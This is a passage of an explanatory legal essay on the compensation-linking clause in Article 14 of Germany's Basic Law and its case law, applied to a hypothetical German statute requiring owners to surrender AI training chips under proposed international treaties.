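# Germany's constitutional rule that an expropriation statute must itself fix compensation, and what it means for a law on surrendering AI chips

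## Article 14 of the Basic Law and what a chip surrender law would do

Article 14 of the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), Germany's constitution since 1949, protects private property and sets the terms on which the state may take it. One of those terms is that a statute permitting an expropriation must itself regulate the type and extent of the compensation, so parliament cannot authorise the taking now and settle the payment in a later law. German lawyers call this rule the Junktimklausel, here translated as the linking clause.

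The clause would be relevant to any German law that made owners give up the computer chips used to train artificial intelligence. Researchers have published draft treaties that would require states to gather such chips in supervised facilities, and a state that joined would need domestic law to make private owners comply. Here, a surrender act means a hypothetical German statute requiring owners to hand over, relocate or destroy AI chips above a set threshold. No state has adopted such a treaty, and no German bill to implement one is publicly known.

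### The text of Article 14

Article 14 has three paragraphs and eight sentences. *Grundgesetz für die Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2025), published by Germany's federal agency for civic education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung), gives its wording as of March 2025.

Article 14 opens by guaranteeing property and the right of inheritance. In *Enteignung und Sozialisierung* ("Expropriation and Socialisation"), a report to fellow professors of public law in the early 1950s, Hans Peter Ipsen interpreted the property guarantee as protecting both the particular things individuals own and private property as a legal institution.

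The rest of the first paragraph lets parliament determine the content and limits of property by statute. Such a statute, called a determination of content and limits (Inhalts- und Schrankenbestimmung), defines or restricts what owners may do. The state normally owes no compensation for it, although unusually heavy burdens can be an exception. A duty to register a group of AI chips, or a ban on using them to train models above a certain size, would on its face be a rule of this type.

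Under the second paragraph, property carries obligations ("Eigentum verpflichtet") and its use should also serve the public good. This social duty helps parliament justify restrictions on use, but it does not authorise the state to take property. The drafters took the wording from the Weimar constitution, and Ipsen complained that commentators were repeating it as a set phrase without interpreting it.

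The third paragraph of Article 14 covers expropriation (Enteignung) and begins by permitting it only for the public good. Expropriation here means that the state takes a specific property right from its owner and acquires it, for itself or another beneficiary, to serve a public purpose.

The linking clause, which comes next, allows expropriation only by or under a statute that regulates the type and extent of compensation ("Art und Ausmaß der Entschädigung"). The wording covers two techniques: expropriation by statute (Legalenteignung), in which the act of parliament itself takes the property, and expropriation by order (Administrativenteignung), in which an authority takes it through an individual decision under the act. According to Ipsen, the experts in the drafting committees knew the phrase covering both techniques as "congealed case law", because it recorded what the courts had already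 worked out under the Weimar constitution.

The paragraph also requires the amount of compensation to be set by fairly balancing the interests of the public and of those involved. This leaves parliament some room, since the text does not require full market value, but Ipsen reported that almost every commentator of the time ruled out a nominal sum.

Finally, disputes over the amount of compensation go to the ordinary courts. In Germany these are the civil and criminal courts, headed by the Federal Court of Justice, and they are separate from the administrative courts that usually review official decisions. A company that accepted the loss of its chips but thought the compensation too low would therefore sue in a civil court.

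Article 15 allows parliament to transfer land, natural resources and means of production into public ownership or another form of collective economy. It repeats Article 14's linking clause almost word for word, requiring the statute to regulate the type and extent of compensation. A data centre might well count as a means of production. But Article 15 applies to transfers "for the purpose of socialisation", and a law meant to keep chips out of dangerous training runs probably has a different purpose, so its drafter would have to satisfy Article 14.

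### The Weimar constitution and the word Junktim

Much of Article 14 follows Article 153 of the Weimar constitution of 1919, which also guaranteed property, left its content and limits to statute and stressed the duties of owners. The two differ on compensation for expropriation. Under Article 153, a national statute could exclude compensation or bar owners from suing for it. If a statute took property but contained no rule on payment, judges awarded compensation when the owner sued.

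The Basic Law ended all three practices. Parliament can no longer exclude compensation or bar access to the courts, and judges can no longer repair a statute that omits compensation. Ipsen described this last change with the word Junktim, which he spelled Junctim and which gives the clause its German name. The word comes from the Latin for "joined together" and means a tie between two measures such that neither can go ahead without the other. Ipsen applied it to the tie between an expropriation and the rules on compensation. He concluded that an expropriation statute is valid only if it contains those rules.

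It is less certain that the drafters intended so strict a rule. Ipsen went back to the committee minutes of the Parliamentary Council, the assembly that wrote the Basic Law in Bonn in 1948 and 1949. On 7 October 1948 the committee on basic principles accepted a Social Democratic amendment that would have given owners compensation only where a statute provided for it, but the amendment was missing from the committee's first-reading text. In November an editorial committee proposed that compensation be due unless the statute provided otherwise, in wording close to that of the Weimar constitution. The committee on basic principles rejected this proposal on 30 November.

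The linking clause first appeared at the same meeting. Until then, the draft had said in a separate sentence that the statute also regulates the type and extent of compensation. The committee turned that sentence into a relative clause attached to the one before it. The short minutes contain no explanation for the change. Ipsen thought the members might have wanted only better style, with no legal purpose. The members also do not seem to have discussed the Prussian constitution of 1850, which had gone further and required compensation before the taking.

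Another attempt followed in May 1949, days before the Council finished. The German Party, a small conservative party, feared that the formula about balancing interests might still let parliament exclude payment. It proposed making "appropriate" compensation the rule and reserving balancing for cases of urgent public need, but the proposal failed.

The record shows a deliberate refusal to let statutes exclude compensation, but it shows much less about the grammatical link that later became so important. The strict reading rests on the text and on the courts that applied it. Ipsen also read the clause strictly, although he was no advocate for owners. He opened his report by urging lawyers to read the Basic Law in favour of the welfare state, including the redistribution of property, and he observed with some regret that Article 14 had strengthened the owner's position against the legislature.

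A case about bombed housing showed how much depended on the new text. The Federal Constitutional Court's order *BVerfGE 2, 237* (1953), named for its volume and page in the court's reports, concerned owners of badly damaged city buildings. The currency reform of 1948 had converted mortgage debts at ten to one. A statute of September 1948 then placed a public charge on the land equal to the owner's gain, to help pay for sharing the burdens of the war. The owners called this an expropriation without compensation.

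The court did not need to decide whether the owners were right about the 1948 statute. The Basic Law had not yet come into force, Article 153 had lost its constitutional rank under National Socialism, and the court could find no higher principle that forbade uncompensated expropriation for the general good. It reasoned that such a principle would make part of Article 153 itself void, and nobody had ever treated it as void. By the time an amending statute was passed in August 1949, Article 14 bound the legislature, so the court had to examine whether the charge amounted to an expropriation. It held that it did not, and the owners lost. In the court's view, then, an owner's claim to compensation came from the constitution in force at the time of the taking.

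### How a property case reaches the Federal Constitutional Court

The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe decides whether statutes comply with the Basic Law. Under Article 1(3), the fundamental rights, including property, bind parliament as well as officials and judges, so the court can strike down a statute that breaches Article 14 however large the majority that passed it.

According to *What is a constitutional complaint?*, a guide on the Federal Constitutional Court's website, anyone who claims that an act of public authority has violated their fundamental rights can lodge a constitutional complaint (Verfassungsbeschwerde). The act may come from parliament, an authority or a court. But complaints aimed directly at a statute are exceptional, and owners normally have to challenge the official decision in the other courts before they turn to the Constitutional Court. The owners of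 the bombed housing brought one of these exceptional complaints. A surrender act that itself transferred ownership of chips on a fixed date could lead to another, since owners would have no separate official decision to challenge.

Suppose an authority orders a company to deliver its chips and the company challenges the order in an administrative court. If that court considers the surrender act unconstitutional, and its judgment depends on the act's validity, it may not set the act aside itself. Article 100(1) requires it to suspend the case and refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. If the referral succeeds, the Constitutional Court declares the provision void or incompatible with the Basic Law, according to its *Specific judicial review proceedings*.

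The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a law without waiting for an owner to sue. A contested surrender act could therefore be before the court within weeks of its passage. The court's *Abstract judicial review proceedings* lists the same two possible outcomes for this kind of review.

The Federal Constitutional Court can void a statute, but it does not award damages. A chip owner who won there would defeat the taking but receive no compensation for the chips.

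### What a surrender act would carry out

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Chips are therefore easier to count and control than software or ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants states to halt work on artificial superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), has built its treaty proposals around chips.

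MIRI's proposals exist in three versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025), contains a revised text with a commentary and appendices. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses the November paper. In both treaty texts, the drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

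Every state has the same central duty to bring each "covered chip cluster" in its territory into facilities that it has declared to an international body, which then supervises them. A cluster is covered if its computing capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, meaning the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would exactly reach the threshold, and three in the same building would exceed it. Chips in different places count together if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task.

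Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100-equivalents with training in mind. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic involved, and require supervision from 10^22 upwards. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. The drafters expected the limit to spare hobbyists, but it would still affect some owners outside the technology industry, since MIRI compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

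Both treaty texts also let the head of the supervising body change the cluster-size threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the body's council confirms it. The notes to the November paper already mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. If a German statute simply adopted the treaty's threshold, a foreign official could, at short notice, increase the number of owners who have to surrender their chips.

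Those owners would be treated more mildly than the word "surrender" suggests, at least at first. Scher and colleagues write that consolidation does not require governments to take ownership. Under their appendix, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, privately owned and monitored, provided the operator can fit the necessary security equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a shared facility, but their owners could go on using the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this especially onerous, because cloud computing customers already work that way. The comparison is a little generous, since the owner of a relocated cluster, unlike a cloud customer, would not have chosen the arrangement and could not leave it.

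Harsher measures may follow. If the supervising body cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. Under the book's draft, a state that breaks the treaty may have to give up AI hardware, and a state that withdraws must either send its covered clusters abroad into approved custody or permanently disable them. The November paper notes that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to destroy if a state persisted in violations. A German company could therefore lose its chips because of its government's actions.

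| | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scher and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising body | International Superintelligence Agency, with a 15-member council | Coalition Technical Body, under a council of the US and China | Same as the November paper |
| Threshold | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Time to consolidate | 120 days | 120 days in the treaty text; up to two years for the smallest clusters in an appendix | No figure |
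| Ownership | No transfer to the state required | Owners may keep it | No provision mentioned |
| Payment to owners | No clause | Governments "may offer compensation" | No provision mentioned |

A German surrender act might thus have to provide for supervising chips on the owner's premises, moving them while the owner keeps title, acquiring them for the state, and disabling or destroying them. Some of these measures may count as expropriation and others as determinations of the content and limits of property. Under the Constitutional Court's 2016 ruling on nuclear power, the classification depends largely on whether the thing taken goes to a new holder, either the state or a third party.

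The drafts offer a German legislator very little on payment. The book's version provides for contributions to the supervising agency's budget but has no clause on paying owners. The November paper's passage on compensation covers only inducements for people who bring in their chips voluntarily: governments could buy the hardware outright, subsidise the electricity in a monitored facility, or pay a reduced price for broken chips to certify their destruction. It does not cover owners who refuse and whom the state then compels. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might use its constitutional power to seize private property for public purposes, so long as it pays appropriate compensation, but they offer no equivalent for other countries. Germany would have to find the money and write the rules itself, and the surrender act would have to contain those rules for every operation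 that counts as an expropriation.

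## What the linking clause demands and what happens when a statute ignores it

The Federal Constitutional Court gave the linking clause its force on 21 July 1955, when it held that an expropriation statute without a proper rule on compensation is unconstitutional as a whole (*BVerfGE 4, 219*). The power to take the property is therefore invalid along with the defective compensation rule.

Thirteen years later, the Federal Constitutional Court reaffirmed this view in *BVerfGE 24, 367* (1968), a case about a Hamburg statute that had turned private dike land into public property after the flood of 1962. It held that a statute is unconstitutional if it contains no rule on compensation or if its rule fails to balance the interests of the public and the owners fairly. Had the court struck out only the bad rule, the state would have kept its power to take property and judges would have had to work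 out the payment, roughly as under the Weimar constitution.

Saying that "the whole statute" is invalid may go further than the court has had to decide. The Hamburg landowners challenged the section on compensation, and the judges reasoned that if the owners were right, the section transferring their land would be invalid too. The court upheld the compensation section, so the dikes stayed public and it did not have to decide what would happen to provisions that did not take property. A surrender act would probably contain some of these, such as a duty to register chip clusters, and it is uncertain whether they would remain valid if the power to take chips were struck down.

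Because the taking depends on the compensation rule, owners can also challenge that rule sooner. In 1968 the court allowed owners to bring a constitutional complaint against the compensation rule of an expropriation statute without first challenging the official decision. The Hamburg owners could attack the rule straight away, even though an authority still had to fix the sum due to each of them.

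The clause binds only statutes passed under the Basic Law. In 1977 the court held that expropriation statutes from before 1949 are exempt, which is understandable, since the rule did not exist when they were passed. A surrender act would be new, so the exemption would not cover it.

### What parliament has to settle itself

Under the 1968 ruling, setting the "type and extent" of compensation means deciding whether owners receive money or something else, such as replacement land or rights, and choosing the basis and standards for valuation. Parliament must make these choices itself and cannot leave them to officials or judges. Officials then apply the statutory standards to the individual item. If the owner disputes the result, a court checks whether the officials identified all the relevant value factors and calculated correctly.

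The linking clause would not allow a surrender act to let a ministry set the compensation by ordinance and revise it every few months, although this would be a convenient way to keep up with fast-moving hardware prices. The ministry would then be choosing the standard for compensation, which Parliament must choose itself. Parliament could, for instance, choose the market value on a certain date and leave the ministry to collect the prices.

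The rules need not all be in one statute. Weyreuther (1980), in *Über die Verfassungswidrigkeit salvatorischer Entschädigungsregelungen im Enteignungsrecht* ("On the unconstitutionality of catch-all compensation rules in expropriation law"), pointed to a May 1977 decision in which the Constitutional Court read the Passenger Transport Act together with a federal state's expropriation law. Weyreuther, a judge at the Federal Administrative Court, thought this loosened the idea that parliament must regulate the taking and the payment in a single act. A surrender act could therefore probably refer to compensation rules in an existing statute, provided those rules suit chips, which rules written for farmland might not.

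While bills are still in draft, lawyers argue about how detailed the compensation rules must be. Grzeszick (2022) examined a competition bill that would have allowed the Federal Cartel Office to break up companies by forcing them to sell parts of their business. In his view, a forced sale may bring in less than full compensation, the state must then make up the difference, and parliament must regulate this duty "at least in outline". The bill contained no such rule, so he considered it unconstitutional. The fuel industry's association published the opinion, and its members had an obvious interest in that result. It is also unclear whether a forced sale to a private buyer is an expropriation. But a surrender act could likewise oblige owners to sell their chips to an approved data-centre operator, and its drafter should then expect a similar opinion before the bill's first reading.

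### What the clause is for

Much of what the linking clause appears to require would apply without it, because officials need a statutory basis for any intrusion on a citizen's rights and parliament may not give them a blank authorisation. Weyreuther concluded that the clause adds a requirement that parliament deal with compensation in the same step as the expropriation. He attributed to this requirement a warning function (Warnfunktion) and a linking function (Verknüpfungsfunktion).

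The linking clause serves as a warning to parliament. Members who have to write down what owners will receive can hardly overlook that they are expropriating someone, and they see the likely cost before they vote. At mid-2025 prices, 1,000 H100s in a data centre would be worth about $31 million. Parliament might decide that the purpose justifies the expense, or it might narrow the duty to surrender chips. If the bill left compensation open, the cost might never come up in the debate.

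The linking clause protects owners by guaranteeing them a claim to payment for any taking and letting them look up the terms as soon as the order arrives.

German lawyers also see the clause as a safeguard for parliament's control over public money. A judge who awards compensation without a statutory basis is spending funds that no parliament has approved. This happened regularly in the 1970s. Municipalities were often the first that had to pay, but as public bodies they could not bring a constitutional complaint against the civil judgments.

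These purposes do not always favour the same side. An owner who has lost the use of a property may well prefer a civil judge with wide discretion to a strict rule about what parliament should have written. That was the owner's preference in the leading case on the clause.

### The gravel pit near Rheine

The dispute began with a sand and gravel works north of Münster. Its operator had been digging since 1936 on two neighbouring plots, one leased from a farmer, and had reached the groundwater. The pit lay inside the protection zone of a waterworks that the town of Rheine had built nearby.

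Under the Water Resources Act of 1957, anyone who wanted to use groundwater needed official permission. The authority had to refuse if the use endangered the public good, especially the drinking water supply. Even without such a danger, nobody had a right to permission. In 1965 the operator applied to continue digging. The authority refused in October 1973 because the nearest part of the site was only 120 metres from the wells and pollution in the pit could easily reach them.

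The operator lodged an administrative objection, which failed, but did not sue for the permission. Instead it asked for compensation and, when the authority refused this too, sued the state of North Rhine-Westphalia in the civil courts. It argued that the refusal of the permission amounted to an expropriation of both the land and the business. The regional court agreed, and the state lost its first appeal.

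Suing for money was a sensible choice in 1973. In January and July of that year, the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, had ruled that landowners could claim compensation for expropriation if the water authorities stopped them from digging gravel. The Water Resources Act did not provide for such a claim, so the court applied section 19(3), which covered compensation in water protection areas, by analogy.

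These awards rested on a general theory of property. The Federal Court of Justice assumed that owners must accept some burden for the common good, and that a burden above a certain threshold becomes an expropriation for which the state must pay. The civil judges decided where that threshold lay. In his 1986 essay *Über Pflöcke im wandernden Rechtsboden* ("On stakes in shifting legal ground"), Winter describes how parliament therefore learned from the courts only afterwards whether it had expropriated anyone.

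In February 1978 the Federal Administrative Court found the groundwater rules constitutional. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed when the gravel case reached it that July. It gave up its analogy, suspended the proceedings and asked the Constitutional Court whether the rules were compatible with the property guarantee. It thought they left landowners with nothing secure, since any digging that touched groundwater depended on an official's view of the public good. It argued that a strong public interest could justify an expropriation with compensation, but not making one owner bear the loss for everyone who drank the water. The federal government replied that groundwater is scarce and easily spoiled, that the restriction followed from the land's position beside a waterworks and was not an accident, and that the operator had benefited from the pit for 37 years.

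In *BVerfGE 58, 300* (1981), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the groundwater rules. It held that ownership of land does not include the groundwater beneath it. An owner's rights end in principle where the soil meets the water, much as they end at the boundary with the neighbour. The rules therefore determined the content and limits of ownership, and the linking clause did not apply to them. The court also upheld the transitional provision, which had let existing users continue for five years from March 1960 or, if they applied in time, until the authority decided on their application.

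Lawyers remember the ruling more for its preliminary section on whether the referral was admissible than for its account of groundwater. To decide admissibility, the court had to set out the powers of each court when an owner alleges an expropriation.

### Why an owner cannot accept the taking and claim the money

The gravel-pit ruling confines the civil courts to the task Article 14(3) gives them, deciding disputes over the amount of compensation. A civil court may ask whether a valid statute gives the owner a claim and whether the authority calculated the compensation properly. If no statute provides for compensation, the court may not award any. The 1973 awards had no basis that the Constitutional Court could accept.

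The Constitutional Court also rejected the idea that an excessive burden on property turns into an expropriation. A law that defines the content and limits of property is unconstitutional if it goes too far, but it does not become an expropriation law, and the authority that applies it does not expropriate anyone. The remedy is to have the measure annulled.

The most important consequence for owners is that they cannot choose between challenging an order and accepting it in return for compensation. An owner who believes an order is an expropriation, when the statute provides no compensation, must ask the administrative courts to annul it. An owner who misses the deadline for a challenge, normally a month, also loses the claim to money. In the court's view, people who could have defended their property but did not cannot make the public pay for the loss.

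The reasoning is that the property guarantee protects the owner's right to keep the property itself. The owner has to give it up, and receives compensation in its place, only if the taking meets every condition in Article 14(3). If owners could waive those conditions in exchange for money, the state could in effect expropriate without a valid statute whenever the owner preferred cash.

The court did not think this was too much to expect of owners, since they only have to check whether the statute contains a rule on compensation. That is easy when the statute has no such rule, but much harder when the rule may be too vague or the compensation too low, and a small company with a month to react may need expensive advice to find out. The court accepted the referral in the gravel operator's case as an exception, because the case law in 1973 gave the operator no reason to expect that the money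 claim would fail, but no owner could rely on that excuse after 1981.

### The route a challenge takes

Suppose an authority orders a university to hand over 24 H100s under a surrender act that does not mention payment. The university challenges the order in an administrative court, which reviews both the facts and the law. The judges first ask whether, at the time of the order, the university held a right that the state could expropriate, and then whether the taking serves the public good and is proportionate. They must also check whether the act regulates the type and extent of compensation.

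If the act does not fix compensation, the administrative courts must refer it to the Constitutional Court under Article 100(1). The referral is admissible because the university's case depends on whether the act is valid. Once the Constitutional Court declares the act void, the administrative court annuls the order, because an order without a valid statutory basis violates the university's property right. If the administrative courts see no defect and uphold the order, the university can still lodge a constitutional complaint after exhausting its appeals.

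A civil suit over the amount of compensation can lead to the same result. Suppose a cloud company surrenders its chips and then sues for more money, arguing that the statutory rate is unfairly low. If the judges agree that the rate falls below what Article 14(3) demands, they cannot award a higher one themselves. They have to refer the act to the Constitutional Court, and if that court shares their view, it strikes down the power to take the chips along with the rate. The company then loses the statutory basis for any payment.

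In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that the compensation claims it had developed could not rest on Article 14(3), and based them on customary law instead. According to Winter, it kept both the claim for unlawful interference with property and the claim for lawful measures that burden an owner too heavily. An owner who had failed to challenge the measure did not automatically lose compensation, because the court treated the failure as contributory fault. Winter thought the court examined this fault only weakly.

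Winter accepted the claim for unlawful interference, which he regarded as ordinary damages for wrongful conduct by the state. He called the other claim unconstitutional because it gave civil judges back the power to decide what counts as expropriation. His essay is openly partisan in favour of parliament's freedom to reshape property for environmental ends, but he identified a real tension between the two courts.

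These customary claims are unlikely to help chip owners. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice itself refused to apply them to harm caused by an unconstitutional act of parliament or by its enforcement. An owner who surrendered chips under a defective act would be seeking compensation for that kind of harm.

### Catch-all compensation clauses

A drafter who is unsure which of a statute's measures count as expropriations may want a safeguard, usually a catch-all compensation clause (salvatorische Klausel). Such a clause provides for payment if a measure turns out to be an expropriation, without specifying which measures are.

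The standard example is section 15 of the Economic Security Act (Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz), a statute of the 1960s for securing industrial output for defence. The 1968 version quoted by Weyreuther provides for compensation in money if a measure under the act "constitutes an expropriation". The amount is based on the usual payment for a comparable service in business. If no such payment exists, the amount must fairly balance the interests of the public and of those involved.

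The provision does specify money as the type of compensation and gives a usable standard for ordinary goods, although its fallback only repeats the formula in Article 14(3). Its weakness is the opening condition, because no reader can tell from it which measures will cost the state money, and neither could the members who voted for it.

Such clauses were common. Weyreuther listed nine further examples from federal and state laws on matters such as hunting, fishing, forests, roads and historic monuments. One was section 19(3) of the Water Resources Act. The Federal Court of Justice had relied on this catch-all clause to award gravel diggers compensation that parliament had never decided to pay.

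Weyreuther considered these clauses unconstitutional. If the linking clause is meant to warn parliament, a standard sentence that fits any statute defeats that purpose, because parliament can add it without asking whether it is expropriating, how many owners it will affect or how much compensation will cost. Officials and judges then answer those questions case by case, and whatever they award comes out of the budget. Weyreuther rejected such attempts to soften the linking clause, which he called its "detoxification".

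The gravel pit ruling, which came a year after his book, left owners worse off. A company that receives an order under a statute with a catch-all clause has to decide whether the order is an expropriation and whether the clause can support a claim for compensation. If it treats the clause as valid and lets the order stand, it may find out years later that the clause was void and that it is too late to challenge the order, so it would lose the chips and get no money for them.

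Defenders of catch-all clauses reply that parliament cannot foresee everything a statute will do. A law creating nature reserves may leave a thousand owners undisturbed but close one quarry. If parliament had to describe each such case in advance, one unforeseen hardship could invalidate a sensible statute. They would therefore apply the linking clause only to expropriations that parliament could foresee and use a catch-all clause for the rest. Weyreuther devoted several chapters to this difficulty, including the unclear boundaries of the concepts of property and expropriation.

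The reply was persuasive as long as a burden could become an expropriation merely by being too heavy. It has lost much of its force since the Federal Constitutional Court's 2016 ruling on nuclear power, which confined expropriation to transfers to a new holder. An unforeseen burden on a quarry owner, for example, no longer counts as an expropriation. A parliament that orders the transfer of chips to a federal agency knows that it is acquiring them. It may not know how many owners will be affected or what the chips will be worth on the day of transfer, but the statute can deal with both by setting a standard for calculating compensation.

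The high courts reached a similar result in stages. After 1981 the Federal Court of Justice and the Federal Administrative Court stopped treating catch-all compensation clauses in conservation and monument laws as expropriation rules under Article 14(3), and read them as promises of settlement for heavy burdens short of expropriation. In 1999, in a case about a listed building, the Constitutional Court found such a clause insufficient even for that purpose. A clause too vague for a restriction on use is presumably also too vague for an outright taking, for which the Basic Law expressly requires rules on the type and extent of compensation.

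The court also requires other parts of expropriation statutes to be specific. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 17. Dezember 2013* (2013), the headnotes to its judgment on the Garzweiler lignite mine, a statute must define the purposes, conditions and projects for which the state may expropriate, and allowing expropriation for any project "serving the public good" is not enough. The judgment dealt with the reasons for taking property, not with payment, so it is only a parallel. Still, a drafter would take a large risk by relying on a catch-all clause for chips that the state means to acquire.

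### A surrender act struck down in mid-operation

A challenge normally suspends an official order until the court decides, but the authority can demand immediate enforcement and probably would with a treaty deadline approaching. An administrative court's referral to the Constitutional Court could easily take longer than the 120 days that MIRI's treaty drafts allow for consolidation, so the ruling might well come after most of the chips had moved.

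The table assumes that the act transfers chips to the state and that this is an expropriation.

| Defect in the surrender act | How it would probably come to light | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on payment | An owner challenges the first delivery order | The act is unconstitutional and the power to take falls |
| Payment left to a later statute | The same, before the later statute exists | The same; the promise of a later law does not save the orders |
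| Yardstick left to a ministry | A challenge to an order, or a civil suit over the sum | The same, because parliament did not choose the yardstick itself |
| Rate unfairly low | A civil suit over the sum, or a direct constitutional complaint | The same; the court cannot substitute a higher rate |
| Catch-all clause only | Either route, possibly years later | Probably the same, with doubt for everyone until the ruling |

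Owners who challenged their orders in time would have them annulled. They could then demand back any chips held in a government facility, but not in the civil proceedings over compensation. The Constitutional Court noted in 1981 that those proceedings do not cover claims to undo the consequences of a void law. If the authority had already destroyed the chips or sent them abroad, annulment would help the owners much less, and the 1987 ruling makes compensation for the loss doubtful.

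Owners who had complied without a challenge would be worse off. Under section 79(2) of the Federal Constitutional Court Act, decisions that can no longer be contested remain in place even when the court voids the statute behind them, although the state may no longer enforce them. A company that had missed its deadline and still had its chips could therefore keep them, while one that had delivered promptly would face a final order and have no valid compensation rule to rely on. Once their lawyers had noticed the defect, companies would have every reason to challenge the law before cooperating, but a 120-day programme needs prompt cooperation.

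If the act itself had transferred ownership on a fixed date, there would be no individual orders to become final. A void act transfers nothing, so in principle every owner would still hold title to their chips, even though someone else would by then have possession of them.

The Constitutional Court could limit the disruption by declaring the act incompatible with the Basic Law but leaving it in force while parliament corrected it, as it did with parts of the nuclear phase-out law in 2016. But that law restricted the use of power stations and expropriated nobody. Leaving an expropriation statute in force would let the state go on taking property without the compensation rule that Article 14 requires, so a government could not count on the court doing so. The government would more likely have to return to parliament for a new act with proper compensation and then issue its orders again. Until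 then, German owners would be entitled to keep their chips, and Germany's treaty partners would have to wait.

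## Is the surrender of chips an expropriation? The test from the 2016 nuclear ruling

The linking clause applies only to expropriations, so the drafter of a surrender act must first know which ways of taking chips from their owners count as expropriation. The leading authority is the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 6 December 2016 on the closure of Germany's nuclear power stations (*BVerfGE 143, 246*). That case is fairly similar to the surrender of chips, because the power stations' owners had also invested heavily in a lawful technology before parliament decided it was too dangerous.

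### From the 2002 phase-out to fixed shutdown dates

In June 2000 the federal coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. Parliament put the agreement into a statute in April 2002, which gave each power station a residual electricity volume (Reststrommenge), the amount of electricity it could still produce before it had to close. Fehling and Overkamp, in *Beschleunigter Atomausstieg nach Fukushima* ("Accelerated nuclear phase-out after Fukushima"), explain that the volumes were based on 32 years of operation per station, long enough for the owners to recover their costs and make a reasonable profit. Companies could transfer volumes between stations, usually from an older one to a newer one. The statute set no closing dates, so a station that ran at low output could stay open longer.

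The coalition of Christian Democrats and Liberals that took office in 2009 wanted to keep nuclear power as a "bridging technology". In December 2010 parliament granted the stations additional volumes of electricity to generate, which extended their operating lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days the German government took seven stations off the grid for three months, a step the courts later found unlawful.

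Parliament then cancelled the additional volumes in an act of 31 July 2011, which also fixed a closing date for every station for the first time. Eight stations immediately lost the right to produce electricity. The other nine had to follow in stages between the end of 2015 and the end of 2022, according to Ludwigs, in *Die Energiewende im Zeichen des Europa- und Verfassungsrechts* ("The energy transition in the light of European and constitutional law"), a 2014 article based on his inaugural lecture at Würzburg.

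E.ON, RWE, Vattenfall and the company that operated the Krümmel station filed constitutional complaints directly against the act. Ludwigs reported that the three groups estimated their losses at about €15 billion, while the political monthly Blätter later put them at €19 billion. The fourth large operator, EnBW, could not invoke the property guarantee because it belonged mainly to the state of Baden-Württemberg. Vattenfall was allowed to invoke it as an exception, even though the Swedish state owned the company.

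The companies' first argument relied on the linking clause. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Additional information and outline of the oral hearing* (2016), they claimed that the cancelled volumes and fixed dates amounted to an expropriation, and that the act was unconstitutional because it contained no rules on compensation. If they had been right about the expropriation, they would have won on that ground alone. They also argued that even if the act only determined the content and limits of their property, it burdened them disproportionately.

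The court held that the act did not expropriate anyone. It upheld most of the act but required parliament to relieve some of the companies' losses by June 2018.

### A change of owner and an acquisition

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) contain a two-part test for expropriation. The state must take property away by changing who owns it, and in doing so it must acquire the property for itself or another beneficiary. German lawyers call this second part the acquisition of goods (Güterbeschaffung).

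The first part of the test is met only if the state removes a specific property right, in whole or in part, to carry out a public task. The court therefore had to decide what the companies owned. They owned the sites and the power stations, and the property guarantee covered their possession and use of both. But their operating licences were not property in the constitutional sense, because a licence to run a dangerous plant is a state permission that the holder cannot freely sell and has not earned to any great extent through its own efforts.

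The electricity volumes were not separate property either. A company could transfer them only to another German nuclear station, and without a station they were worthless. In the court's view, they measured how much an owner could still use its power station. Cancelling them reduced that use but did not take away anything a person could own separately.

RWE had a better argument for one set of electricity volumes. It had received them for its closed station at Mülheim-Kärlich in a settlement in which it dropped a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The court left open whether these volumes were property in their own right. Even if they were, there was no expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired them.

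Chips raise fewer difficulties at this stage because a chip is a movable thing with an owner, who can hand it over. But if Germany introduced licences for large clusters and parliament later cancelled them, the holders would lose a state permission, and the cancellation would count as a restriction on the use of their chips.

The Federal Constitutional Court holds that such restrictions can never be expropriations, "even if they entirely or almost entirely devalue the use of the property". An owner who may no longer run a machine still owns it, and nobody else has gained a right to it. The companies tried to avoid this rule by relying on the constitutional lawyer Fritz Ossenbühl's idea of a "quantitative partial expropriation". On this view, a statute that cuts years from the life of a power station takes away a measurable part of the property.

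The court replied that part of the property must change hands. If the state takes a permanent right to run a cable across a field, the farmer keeps the field, but the state now holds a right that used to be part of the farmer's ownership. This can be a partial expropriation. Closing a power station twelve years early gives nobody a comparable right.

The rule is harsh on owners whose property becomes useless, but it is consistent with the gravel-pit ruling of 1981. In that ruling, the court rejected the civil courts' view that a severe enough restriction becomes an expropriation.

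### Why the court requires an acquisition

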